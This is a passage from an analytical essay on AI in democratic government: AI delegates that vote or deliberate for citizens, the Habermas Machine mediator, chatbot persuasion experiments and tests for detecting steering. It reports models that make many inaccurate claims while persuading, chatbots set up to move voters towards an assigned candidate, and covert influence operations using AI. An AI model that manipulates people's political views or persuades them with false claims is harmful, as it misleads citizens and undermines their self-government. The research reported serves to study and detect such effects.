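A government could introduce the system and ask people again in ten years, but by then the system would have helped shape their answers, which is the circularity problem. People might approve because the laws were good, or because they had lost the habit of making laws themselves. Elster's check would be to offer them the vote back and see whether they wanted it. The offer would mean little if the state had already dismissed the officials who knew how to do the work, which is the kind of dependence that alarmed the British participants.

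Surveys also cannot establish what people are owed. Present evidence suggests that most citizens would object to losing their votes. But even if a poll found that most would happily give them up, the minority could still object that nobody else was entitled to give away their votes.

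## Tests of AI systems that stand in for citizens

Researchers have built small versions of the delegates that a government by AI might use, and have mostly tested how often a delegate agrees with the person it represents. Nobody can yet survey people who have lived under such a government.

The case for AI delegates is that elections let voters express little of what they want. An election offers a voter a few bundles of policies, so if she likes one party's health policy and another's tax policy, she has to give one up. Hidalgo's personal bots, an idea he calls augmented democracy, would let each citizen choose policy by policy without studying every bill. Schneier and Sanders imagine officials continuously polling such proxies on long menus of options, so that clumsy wording would not hold back a popular idea for years. The proxy could ask its owner to vote herself on the issues she cares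 about most, and learn from its wrong guesses how often to consult her.

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) suggests that company votes may be a good place to try AI representatives. Mutual funds vote on behalf of millions of investors, mostly without asking them. When the fund manager Vanguard let some investors choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible did. So for most investors, the realistic alternative to an AI representative is having someone else decide how to vote.

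### How a delegate is built

Most designs follow the same steps:

1. The system collects evidence about a person, such as an interview, survey answers, past votes or just her age and politics.
2. It stores this evidence as a profile. Developers may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on people's recorded choices.
3. The model reads a new question and writes an opinion, ranks the options or casts a vote for her.
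4. A rule combines the outputs of all the delegates.

The last step, combining the delegates' predictions, can distort the result even if every delegate is accurate. Suppose 100 investors hold equal stakes and each is 60% likely to support a proposal. The fund records a vote of 100 to 0 if it rounds each probability to a yes or no, but 60 to 40 if it adds up the probabilities. Fulay and colleagues leave both methods open.

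Designers also have to decide which of a person's views the delegate should predict. Fulay and colleagues distinguish how an investor would vote now, how she would vote with much more time and knowledge, and what she would conclude after deliberating with other shareholders. These can differ a great deal. If a delegate had perfectly predicted Republicans' views on refugees before America in One Room, its predictions would have been wrong for many of those Republicans by the end of the weekend.

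### Predicting what people think now

Most tests concern people's present views. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Jairo Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, includes an early one that he published with Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo in 2024. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from a set of 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned models on the choices of half the volunteers and tested them on those of the other half. The best model predicted 77% of choices correctly and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

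The study also compared the models with a simple rule that assumes everyone prefers the policies of the candidate on their own side. The models did better than this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also correctly predicted between 65% and 77% of choices between two policies from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction. But the models were given only the volunteers' age, politics and similar details, so their predictions were based on the kind of person each volunteer was. They were less accurate for conservatives and for people without a college education.

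More information about a person helps an agent predict her answers, though less than one might expect. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an agent from each interview. They divided each agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If someone repeats 80 of 100 answers two weeks later and her agent matches 66, the agent scores 66/80, or 0.83. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the agents scored 0.83 on a general social survey, while agents that knew only demographic details scored 0.74. This scoring is fair because no agent could reliably agree with a person more often than she agrees with herself. But her inconsistency also means that on some questions she has no settled view to predict.

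High accuracy can also hide a failure to tell people apart. Another project, Twin-2K-500, collected more than 500 answers from each participant to build "digital twins", models of particular people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) puts the twins' accuracy at 71.7%, about 88% of the rate at which people repeat their own answers. But *Who are you?* (2026) cites a test on 164 outcomes in which the correlation between the twins' answers and the participants' was only 0.20, where 1 is perfect.

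The two tests may have used different questions, but both results could hold for the same question. If 90 of 100 residents want a new library, a system that answers yes for everybody is 90% accurate but identifies none of the ten opponents. That may be enough to forecast the result, but a delegate is supposed to speak for each of the ten.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a different distortion, in which twins gave more rational and better-informed answers than the people they copied. The answers of such a twin no longer match its owner's current views and may not be the ones she would reach by learning more, though some owners might welcome the difference.

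### Judging a delegate by the outcome

Copying a person's answers may be the wrong test. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that cloning is too strict, because a delegate need not copy details that make no difference to the decision. They also think it too lax, because small errors can build up over several rounds of discussion. They propose instead that a delegate is faithful if using it leaves people as satisfied with the outcome, on average, as they would have been had they taken part themselves. In simplified form, the gap is

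max over τ and Q of | E[Q(ω) with the people] − E[Q(ω) with the delegates] |

Here τ is the procedure that turns contributions into a decision ω, Q scores that decision for the participants, and E is the average over chance. A smaller largest gap means better delegates.

Jarrett and colleagues used data from 2,290 people in Britain who discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a group statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers replaced only the criticisms, using ones written by AI delegates. One participant supported a wealth tax, provided it was not so severe that rich people left. The larger fine-tuned delegate raised the same concern, while the smaller one agreed with the draft. The researchers then used a model to estimate people's agreement with the final statements. Fine-tuned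 delegates caused little or no loss in estimated agreement, whereas delegates without that training caused a significant loss.

A delegate passes this test more easily when each individual has less influence on the outcome. The mediator tended to ignore unusual criticisms, so replacing one person's criticism made little difference, whichever delegate wrote the replacement. Similarly, a single delegate voting at random would almost never change the result of a national election. Jarrett and colleagues therefore also ran a harder test, replacing everyone's criticisms at once. Their definition still assumes that each participant has fixed preferences by which to score the outcome, an assumption Buchanan criticised in Arrow's work. They built the delegates for simulation and do not recommend them as substitutes for human accountability.

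The voting rule affects how much individual errors matter. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) gave models the profiles of real voters and had them fill in the same ballots. The models matched 84.5% of choices in American presidential elections. The match was about 6% in Aarau, where voters spread points over 33 projects, and 28% in an earlier survey with a simpler choice.

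In Aarau, the winning projects chosen by AI and human voters matched much better than their ballots did. Under equal shares, which was Aarau's counting rule, and under a similar proportional rule, the AI result was on average about 70% consistent with the human one. Consistency was considerably lower under the usual method, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Pournaras concludes that fair voting methods can protect democracy from the errors of AI voters.

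The method of equal shares tends to fund cheap projects that need few supporters, so its results change little when the set of voters changes. When 80% of Aarau's voters were removed and not replaced with AI votes, 84% of the winning projects stayed the same. A stable result is therefore weak evidence that the AI delegates predicted voters' preferences accurately.

Majumdar and colleagues also had models vote for people whose profiles suggested they might abstain because they had little interest in politics, little trust in institutions or little skill with computers. This brought the outcome closer to the full-turnout result than having models vote for randomly chosen people did. But the researchers needed these people's real ballots for comparison, so all of them had voted, and habitual abstainers may want different things from people who vote.

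### Habermolt

The delegates in the tests so far never acted for anyone, but *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. By May 2026, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions across 140 deliberations on the site.

A user chats with an agent, which keeps notes on her views. At intervals she chooses, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those its notes seem to cover. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences on her behalf, may propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks all the proposed statements. The Schulze method then picks a winner by comparing the statements in pairs. If the majorities form a cycle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it follows the strongest chain of victories. A user can also send her agent to a particular deliberation, and it then interviews her on the topic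 first. When the agent joins a deliberation on its own, she may not know that she has contributed.

Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, and those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran on their own systems, probably with a wider range of models, scored 0.747. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive, and note length correlated slightly with similarity (0.15).

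Similar opinions may be accurate, because the users may agree. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people willing to be interviewed may have more unusual views. Still, 36 people would be unlikely to choose the same opening words. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflect the model's own outlook instead of its information about the user. Many users probably had no view on technical safety governance until somebody asked. The agent has instructions to say when the notes give no clear signal, but a model can easily produce a plausible opinion instead.

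Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's method of combining the agents' views into one statement with nine other methods on ten deliberations. Two AI judges rated how well each statement represented the participants and how practical it was, meaning how easily an official could act on it. Habermolt's statements were the most representative, but the judges gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for practicality. Statements from one model that was simply asked to read all the opinions and be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

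They see a trade-off between specificity and support, because a statement that names a deadline or a responsible body will lose some supporters. The two judges disagreed about how large the loss was. One preferred the specific statement to a plain summary for 26% of the participants, and the other for 87%. No person rated the statements, and the judges relied on the agents' notes and opinions, so a statement could score well because it matched the views of an agent that had misunderstood its user.

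Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote, or may never have checked it.

In the few detailed corrections, users toned down exaggerations, for instance by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. They also added considerations the agent had left out, and one complained that she could not understand her own opinion as the agent had written it. The exaggeration may partly come from Habermolt's instructions, which forbid agents to hedge or present both sides.

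When a user edits an opinion on Habermolt, the site has no way to distinguish a correction to her agent from a change of mind. Corrections to the agent's notes also affect only future contributions, so the more active an agent has been, the more old errors its user must find and fix by hand. Schneier and Sanders rely on owners to correct their own proxies, but few users did so on Habermolt.

### Predicting views that people have not yet formed

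Predicting how a person would change her mind is harder than predicting what she thinks now. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, created personas with the party, age, income and other details of the 526 participants in America in One Room. The personas answered the survey, read balanced information and answered again. The table shows the change in the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, of negative statements about the other party, such as that its supporters were not thinking clearly.

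| Who answered | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

When Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility still fell by 0.75 with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, so some of the movement had nothing to do with the arguments. But the comparison with real participants is uneven, because they also spent the weekend in discussion while the models only received information. The experiment therefore compares predicted views after reflection with real views after discussion. Each persona was also built from only 13 facts, far fewer than would describe a real delegate.

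Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested views after discussion more directly, with newer models. Their agents debated Korean policy questions in groups of six, and 35% to 50% changed sides over three rounds. When the researchers reran the debates but showed each agent only its own earlier contributions, the groups ended in nearly the same place with five of the six models. Most of the apparent persuasion therefore did not depend on the other agents' arguments. In Tanzania, by contrast, discussion had changed people's opinions, but information alone had hardly changed them.

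AI judges scored discussion quality as highly in groups where nobody changed sides as in groups where many did, so reading the simulated debates would not have revealed the problem.

Jang and colleagues also built agents from the survey answers of 498 people interviewed for South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors. The agents did not reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed. The models might have done better with step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers had switched off. The researchers suggest using simulated debates to find arguments that officials may have missed, which does not require the agents to resemble the public.

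### If the delegate is accurate

Better models and fuller records will probably remove many of these errors. An AI delegate that always votes as its owner would vote today cannot misrepresent her, and it may serve her better than a politician who has never met her. But she may still never hear the arguments that might have changed her vote. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) criticizes most AI tools for democracy because they infer preferences and "are not intended to *transform* them".

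Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether accuracy is all that people want from a delegate. Each of 746 Americans used three methods, in random order, to help divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them in such a discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for having an agent speak for them and 6.1 for the single AI.

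Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the gap between having an agent and taking part. This is good evidence that people value something about taking part besides having their views correctly recorded, though they rated the two processes about equally fair. One participant felt she had "no agency in the discussion". When the researchers asked participants to imagine discussing the budget with other humans instead, they split evenly between preferring that and preferring an agent.

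Participants still changed their minds when an agent spoke for them. Their own budgets moved by 13.9 percentage points on average, compared with 15.4 when they spoke themselves. Some of the movement in both cases may be inconsistent answering, because no one answered twice without a discussion in between. Participants also rated the discussion as it happened, so they probably followed what their agent said, which someone whose delegate casts hundreds of votes a year would rarely do.

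Two citizens with equally accurate AI delegates could still have unequal influence if one gives better instructions or buys a better model. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions among agents and compared each simulated person's preferred budget with the one the group chose. An agent moved the group closer to its person's budget when that person told it to write more, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence when they spoke later or ran on Claude instead of another company's model.

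Defenders of delegates can fairly reply that nobody deliberates about most public decisions anyway. A citizen without a delegate usually has no say on a parking rule or a company resolution, so she loses no discussion by having one. The objection is much stronger for questions that people would otherwise argue about, such as immigration or taxes. If a delegate made campaigning on those questions unnecessary, its owner would have fewer chances to hear the other side.

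Even on minor questions, a delegate's accuracy depends on its owner continuing to form opinions. If she stops following an issue because her delegate handles it, the delegate will keep voting from an old record of her views. A very accurate delegate could speed up the loss of political skill that Schneier and Sanders fear, because its owner would have less reason to check it. Its makers can check whether it is still accurate only by asking her, and by then she may have few opinions on the issue.

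## Tests of AI systems that inform, persuade and mediate

An AI delegate takes a position on its owner's behalf. Other AI systems leave decisions to people but take part in the discussion beforehand by summarising opinions, asking questions, arguing for a side or helping someone write. To find out whether such a system changes what people want, researchers survey their opinions before and after they use it, as organisers do in a deliberative poll.

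### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher whose theory of public argument inspired it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on small groups in Britain, usually of five people, who never spoke to one another. On each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, a group spent about 15 minutes on these steps:

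1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how he or she would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the drafts that the group will see.
5. People rank those drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
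6. Each person privately criticises the winner, and the machine writes revised drafts that take the criticisms into account.
7. People rank the revised drafts, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Steps 3 and 4 simulate an election, a small version of the perfect predictor. People vote on the drafts afterwards, so a wrong prediction does less harm here than it would if a government enacted the result. But they can vote only on drafts that did well in the simulation, so a wrong prediction could still keep a good compromise off the ballot.

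Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One randomly chosen member of each group wrote a statement for the others and could earn a bonus if the others preferred it to the machine's. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly than the mediators' after the researchers adjusted for length. Independent judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

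People's criticisms improved the statements. Between 64% and 68% of choices favoured the revised statement over the first one. People might have preferred it because it came later and had taken them more effort, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised statements came from a machine that had not received the criticisms. People ranked those lower.

### Which way opinions moved

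To measure whether a group had come closer together, Tessler and colleagues took the difference between the share of members who agreed with a position and the share who disagreed. A group that splits three to two scores 20 points, and one that splits four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% of the total.

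In 75 further groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their score did not change, so seeing other people's opinions was not enough to produce this change. This comparison does not show whether the machine does better than a conversation, because nobody in it talked. Views converged in a similar way in groups that preferred a human mediator's statement, so the cause may be a shared statement rather than anything specific to AI.

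Opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Where a group disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%. The machine's statements do not seem to have underrepresented minority views. People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average, and a computer analysis of the text found that they had 29% of the influence on the first statements and 36% on the revised ones. Reading a statement that the whole group is about to vote on may still show people where most of the others stand, and some may go along with the majority.

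The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. In three weekly one-hour sessions, every group discussed the same nine questions without experts or briefing papers. On five questions, opinion shifted in the same direction across the groups. Support rose from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, from 60% to 75% for reducing the number of people in prison, and from 42% to 57% for encouraging national pride. Opinion on Brexit did not change.

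Such shifts might come from good arguments or from a slant in the language model. Tessler and colleagues checked whether people moved further towards a position when more of the statements they saw leaned that way. They found no statistically clear link, although the estimate for the assembly was positive and the sample could have been too small to detect a modest effect. The assembly also had no control group, so some of the movement may have come from the news or from thinking about the questions for longer.

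### Larger groups and objections

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) considers how the machine might serve thousands of people, but reports no new experiment. It starts from what Fishkin calls a trilemma, the difficulty of including everybody, giving them an equal say and having them deliberate seriously, all at once. A language model can read a thousand opinions at once, but if it looks for a statement everybody can endorse, the result may be bland. People would also struggle to check whether the statement rested on opinions that participants had actually written.

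One proposal would seat 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. An AI system would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters together. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would make errors easier to trace, but the extra rounds would also create more points at which minority views could be dropped. Suppose two people at every table share an objection. If every table's statement leaves it out, the objection disappears in the first round, although 200 residents hold it.

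The predictions may also be less accurate for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English. Tessler and colleagues propose showing participants their predicted rankings of the drafts so that they can correct them. This would help, provided that people check them.

Some critics object to the machine's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussions to be organised around consensus, so a system that searches for the most widely endorsed statement may work against the autonomy he cared about. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing the training data, target and voting rule already means taking a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply in the 2024 paper that people can endorse a statement that fairly records their disagreement. That is a good answer for such statements, but the machine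 was trained to produce statements that people endorse, and they may endorse a statement for other reasons.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people who deliberate through a mediator also miss the trust that can grow between people who meet. Low and colleagues point out that AI has made the mediator's work faster without reducing the participants' work, because they still have to read, write and come back. They built delegates for this reason.

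### A chatbot that asks questions

AI can also prepare people for a discussion among themselves. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute tasks. Some talked to a chatbot, instructed to stay neutral, that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed a policy by text in groups of three. The topics were public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and live facial recognition by the police.

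Groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions, as measured by an established index that rewards giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. About 62% of them scored higher than the median group that had watched the video. Writing alone brought no clear gain. The improvement came from groups whose members disagreed. The researchers used the same language model to run the chatbot and score the discussions, so the scores may be biased towards the style the chatbot had encouraged. However, the model's scores agreed well with another model's scores and with people's ratings of 108 messages.

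By the end, people's opinions had moved about as far in all three conditions, by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale after the chatbot, 0.76 after the writing and 0.79 after the video. The average direction was also the same. But 30% of the chatbot's users had changed their answer before the group discussion began, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. The chatbot seems to have brought forward changes of mind that the discussion would have caused anyway.

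In an earlier experiment, reported in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested ways of wording messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed their position on the policy.

### Chatbots that argue for a side

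In most research on chatbot persuasion, researchers instruct the chatbot to change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each person rated a policy from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes to a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated the policy again. On average, people ended 9.4 points closer to the position the model argued for than a control group did.

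Giving the models personal information about each person added less than half a point to their persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its messages. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Instructions to supply facts and evidence mattered more, producing an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for instructions simply to be persuasive. Models that made more checkable claims tended to persuade more people, at about 0.3 points per claim. Special training, in which a second model chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of the much larger GPT-4o.

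Fact-checks rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. For one version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive choices would move people by about 16 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the source of the persuasion, since a model told to make things up became less accurate but no more persuasive.

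In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*) found that instructing models to use facts made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive but GPT less so. Their chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower, in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. But people spent more time with the AI, because the video lasted a minute at most and the chat ran to several exchanges.

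People are harder to persuade about candidates than about unfamiliar policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The conversations moved people by about two to three points on a 100-point scale, more than a typical political advertisement does, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. On a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than ten points. Discussion in the New Haven poll also moved opinion most on the less familiar issue. Lin and colleagues also ran experiments in Canada and Poland, and found that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

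### Against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with competitive debaters and professional persuaders. The experts had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters also chose the issues and had hours of paid preparation. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

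| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinions | Extra points by which AI moved them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but they never caught up. The AI seems to have won these text chats mainly by saying more. It lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as slowly and as briefly as a person, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

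People were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether people thought the persuader had lied (0.05). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a level that could be zero. The opinion changes in America in One Room had also mostly disappeared after ten months. This fading might not matter to an actor who could talk to the same voters every week, or in the week before an election.

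Persuading people to act is different from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two studies with 14,779 people, a conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The chatbots that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and the fact-heavy approach, which did well at changing opinions, won the fewest. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already sympathised, so a government could mistake a surge of signatures for a change in public opinion.

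All these experiments paid people to take part, and most had them talk to one persuader who argued for one side. Outside a survey, voters can leave the conversation and may hear from both sides. The results show how a conversation can affect people who engage with it, but not how many people would engage.

### Writing assistants

AI writing help can influence people who have not agreed to a political conversation. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which slanted assistants changed both the opinions people expressed in their texts and those they reported afterwards. The study examined 1,291 sessions in which people wrote with an opinionated assistant that suggested text as they typed. Writers began to judge and develop the ideas on the screen instead of searching their memories for ideas, which the study calls "reactive writing". They could reject any suggestion, but the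 assistant had often already chosen the subject.

In the main experiment of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 people wrote a paragraph on a political question, then edited an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 readers, who did not know which was which, rated the paragraphs on 29 qualities, and their ratings of the two kinds differed systematically. So a text can satisfy its author and still give other people the wrong idea of her. This matters for a mediator like the Habermas Machine, which works only from what people write. If many of them wrote their opinions with the same assistant, the mediator might find common ground that the assistant had put there.

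### Uses outside experiments

Governments have more experience with a simpler tool called Polis. People post short statements and vote on one another's, and software sorts the voters into groups with similar opinions. Revel and Pénigaud explain that such tools pick out statements supported by people who otherwise disagree, which they call the bridging hypothesis. Suppose a camp of 700 people and a camp of 300 vote on two statements. The first gets support from 90% of the large camp and 10% of the small one, or 660 people. The second gets support from 62% and 60%, or 614 people. The first would win on a simple count, but a bridging rule would favour the second. Either rule is defensible, but the software's designers choose between them before anyone votes.

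Taiwan's best-known use of Polis was a 2015 consultation about Uber, after which the government adopted rules on matters such as insurance that had support on both sides. Admirers treat this as proof that online discussion can make law, while sceptics reply that officials had no duty to follow the results and that use of the process later declined. The case shows that officials found the results useful, but it is weak evidence about how preferences form. Polis records how people vote on statements, and without surveys of participants before and after, nobody can tell whether it changed their minds or found agreement that already existed.

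In Britain, the think tank Demos is running a €1 million trial called Waves with local councils. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, which Demos published in January 2026, describes the first trial, in the London borough of Camden. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. A group of 41, chosen at random to reflect the borough, then discussed adult social care in three online sessions. The wider public could comment on the group's ideas before it reached its conclusions.

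For part of the time, the small groups had no human facilitator, only software that nudged people who had not spoken. Between 83% and 93% of participants agreed that they had opportunities to share their views in these sessions. But there were long silences at first, and one participant said that two others "hardly said a word". Demos had expected human facilitators to be essential, but was undecided afterwards. Its account covers how people rated the sessions, but not what they wanted from social care before and after, or whether the council changed anything as a result.

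Hackenburg and colleagues, in their study of expert persuaders, cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. The people who run these conversations have good reason to measure how well they work but little reason to publish the results. So the best evidence that AI shifts preferences comes from experiments on paid volunteers, and the public knows much less about these political uses, which may matter most.

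### Telling help from steering

A system steers someone when its operator's choice, and not the strength of the arguments, determines which view she ends up with. In the election experiment by Lin and colleagues, chatbots that the researchers set up to support Harris moved people towards Harris, and those set up to support Trump moved people towards Trump. The arguments for each candidate were the same in both cases, and only the assignment differed. Human canvassers steer people too, but voters usually know which side a canvasser is on.

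With a mediator or an assistant that claims to be neutral, steering is harder to see. The checks in the table could reveal it.

| Check | Sign of steering |
|---|---|
| Give similar groups different systems, and some a human mediator | Opinions end in different places depending on the system |
| Compare users with similar people who did not use the system | Users' opinions move further in one direction |
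| Tell people which claims were false, then ask again | Opinions move back |
| Ask people to put the other side's case, and let opponents judge it | People can argue only for the view they have just adopted |
| Let people correct how the system represents them, and add options | Corrections are hard to make or have no effect on the result |

The first check is the strongest. Suppose half the participants support a plan at the start. If support rises to 60% with every mediator, the arguments are probably responsible. If it rises to 60% with one company's model and falls to 45% with another's, at least one model is steering participants. Several models could share a slant, so some groups need a human mediator. Tessler and colleagues checked whether opinions followed whatever slant the statements happened to have. This is weaker evidence than varying the slant on purpose.

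Li and colleagues ran the second check, and their chatbot passed. They rightly looked at which way people's views moved as well as how far. If 40 people out of 100 each move one point towards a plan, the average distance is the same as when 20 move towards it and 20 away, but only the first change could alter a vote. The study covered three topics and a chatbot instructed to be neutral. Li and colleagues stress that ordinary commercial chatbots, which people use to get answers, might behave differently.

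User satisfaction, disclosure and lasting changes of opinion are weak evidence that an AI system isn't steering people. People may be satisfied with a system that steers them, and in the experiments with canvassers they found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the humans. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to avoid pressing people towards particular conclusions, and they note that a manipulative system could be entirely open about how it works. Checking whether a new opinion lasts doesn't help distinguish steering from fair discussion, because opinions formed in a fair discussion fade too.

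Public bodies could run the second check at little cost. When Camden took the 41 residents' ideas back to the wider public, it could have randomly assigned people to see an AI summary, the residents' own words or nothing, and then asked everyone the same questions about care. With a few hundred answers in each group, the council would have learned whether the summary moved opinion, and in which direction.

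## What follows for the design of AI-assisted government

A council that finds its AI summary changes people's opinions still has to decide what the system may do. Some writers would let AI only advise, others would accept AI delegates that people can correct, and others would give power to whatever governs best. Another group thinks this debate pays too little attention to organised interests.

### Advice that people can refuse

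Revel and Pénigaud argue that a sophisticated AI system should not replace voting, even though every voting rule gives an imperfect picture of what people want. One of their reasons is that people cannot consent to a procedure they don't understand. A voter knows how her ballot is counted, and knows that everybody else knows it too. If a language model reads a million opinions and writes a verdict, nobody can check that it gave them equal weight. An official who misapplies a rule can also lose her job, but nobody can penalize a model. Once people believe that a system is wiser than they are, they may no longer feel qualified to overrule it.

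Opacity is less of a concern in a system that gives each citizen a delegate, publishes the delegates' votes and adds them up, because anyone could repeat the count. The worry about deference is harder to address through design, because it grows as the system improves.

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that a procedure for settling conflicts has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable if the losing side is to have reason to accept the result. They think majority voting with constitutional protection for minorities meets this standard, but a language model does not, because the losers can reasonably suspect bias or tampering and nobody can rerun the decision to prove them wrong. They would therefore keep models out of formal decisions and use them in the informal public sphere to moderate online discussion, reorder social media feeds, translate,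 and help people find information.

Even summarising has risks. When researchers used models to summarise public comments on AI policy for an American agency, the models often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. Lazar and Manuali write that models tend to summarise common points well but rare ones badly, so a summary could leave out the one submission that warns of serious harm. They based this on models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

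Their division between formal and informal uses fits awkwardly with Dewey's and Habermas's view that people form their preferences through discussion in the informal sphere. A model that orders the news may therefore influence a vote more than one that counts the ballots, especially since chatbots can shift opinions by about ten points in one conversation. Keeping AI away from the count protects only the count, so the informal sphere needs its own rules, such as a choice of competing systems and the tests for steering.

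Enríquez and colleagues instead want AI to reduce the effort of getting information and putting an opinion into words, but not the effort of weighing other people's reasons, because weighing those reasons is what changes people's preferences. They also point out that software can read and sort thousands of contributions for the price of the computing, which has fallen about tenfold a year for work of the same quality.

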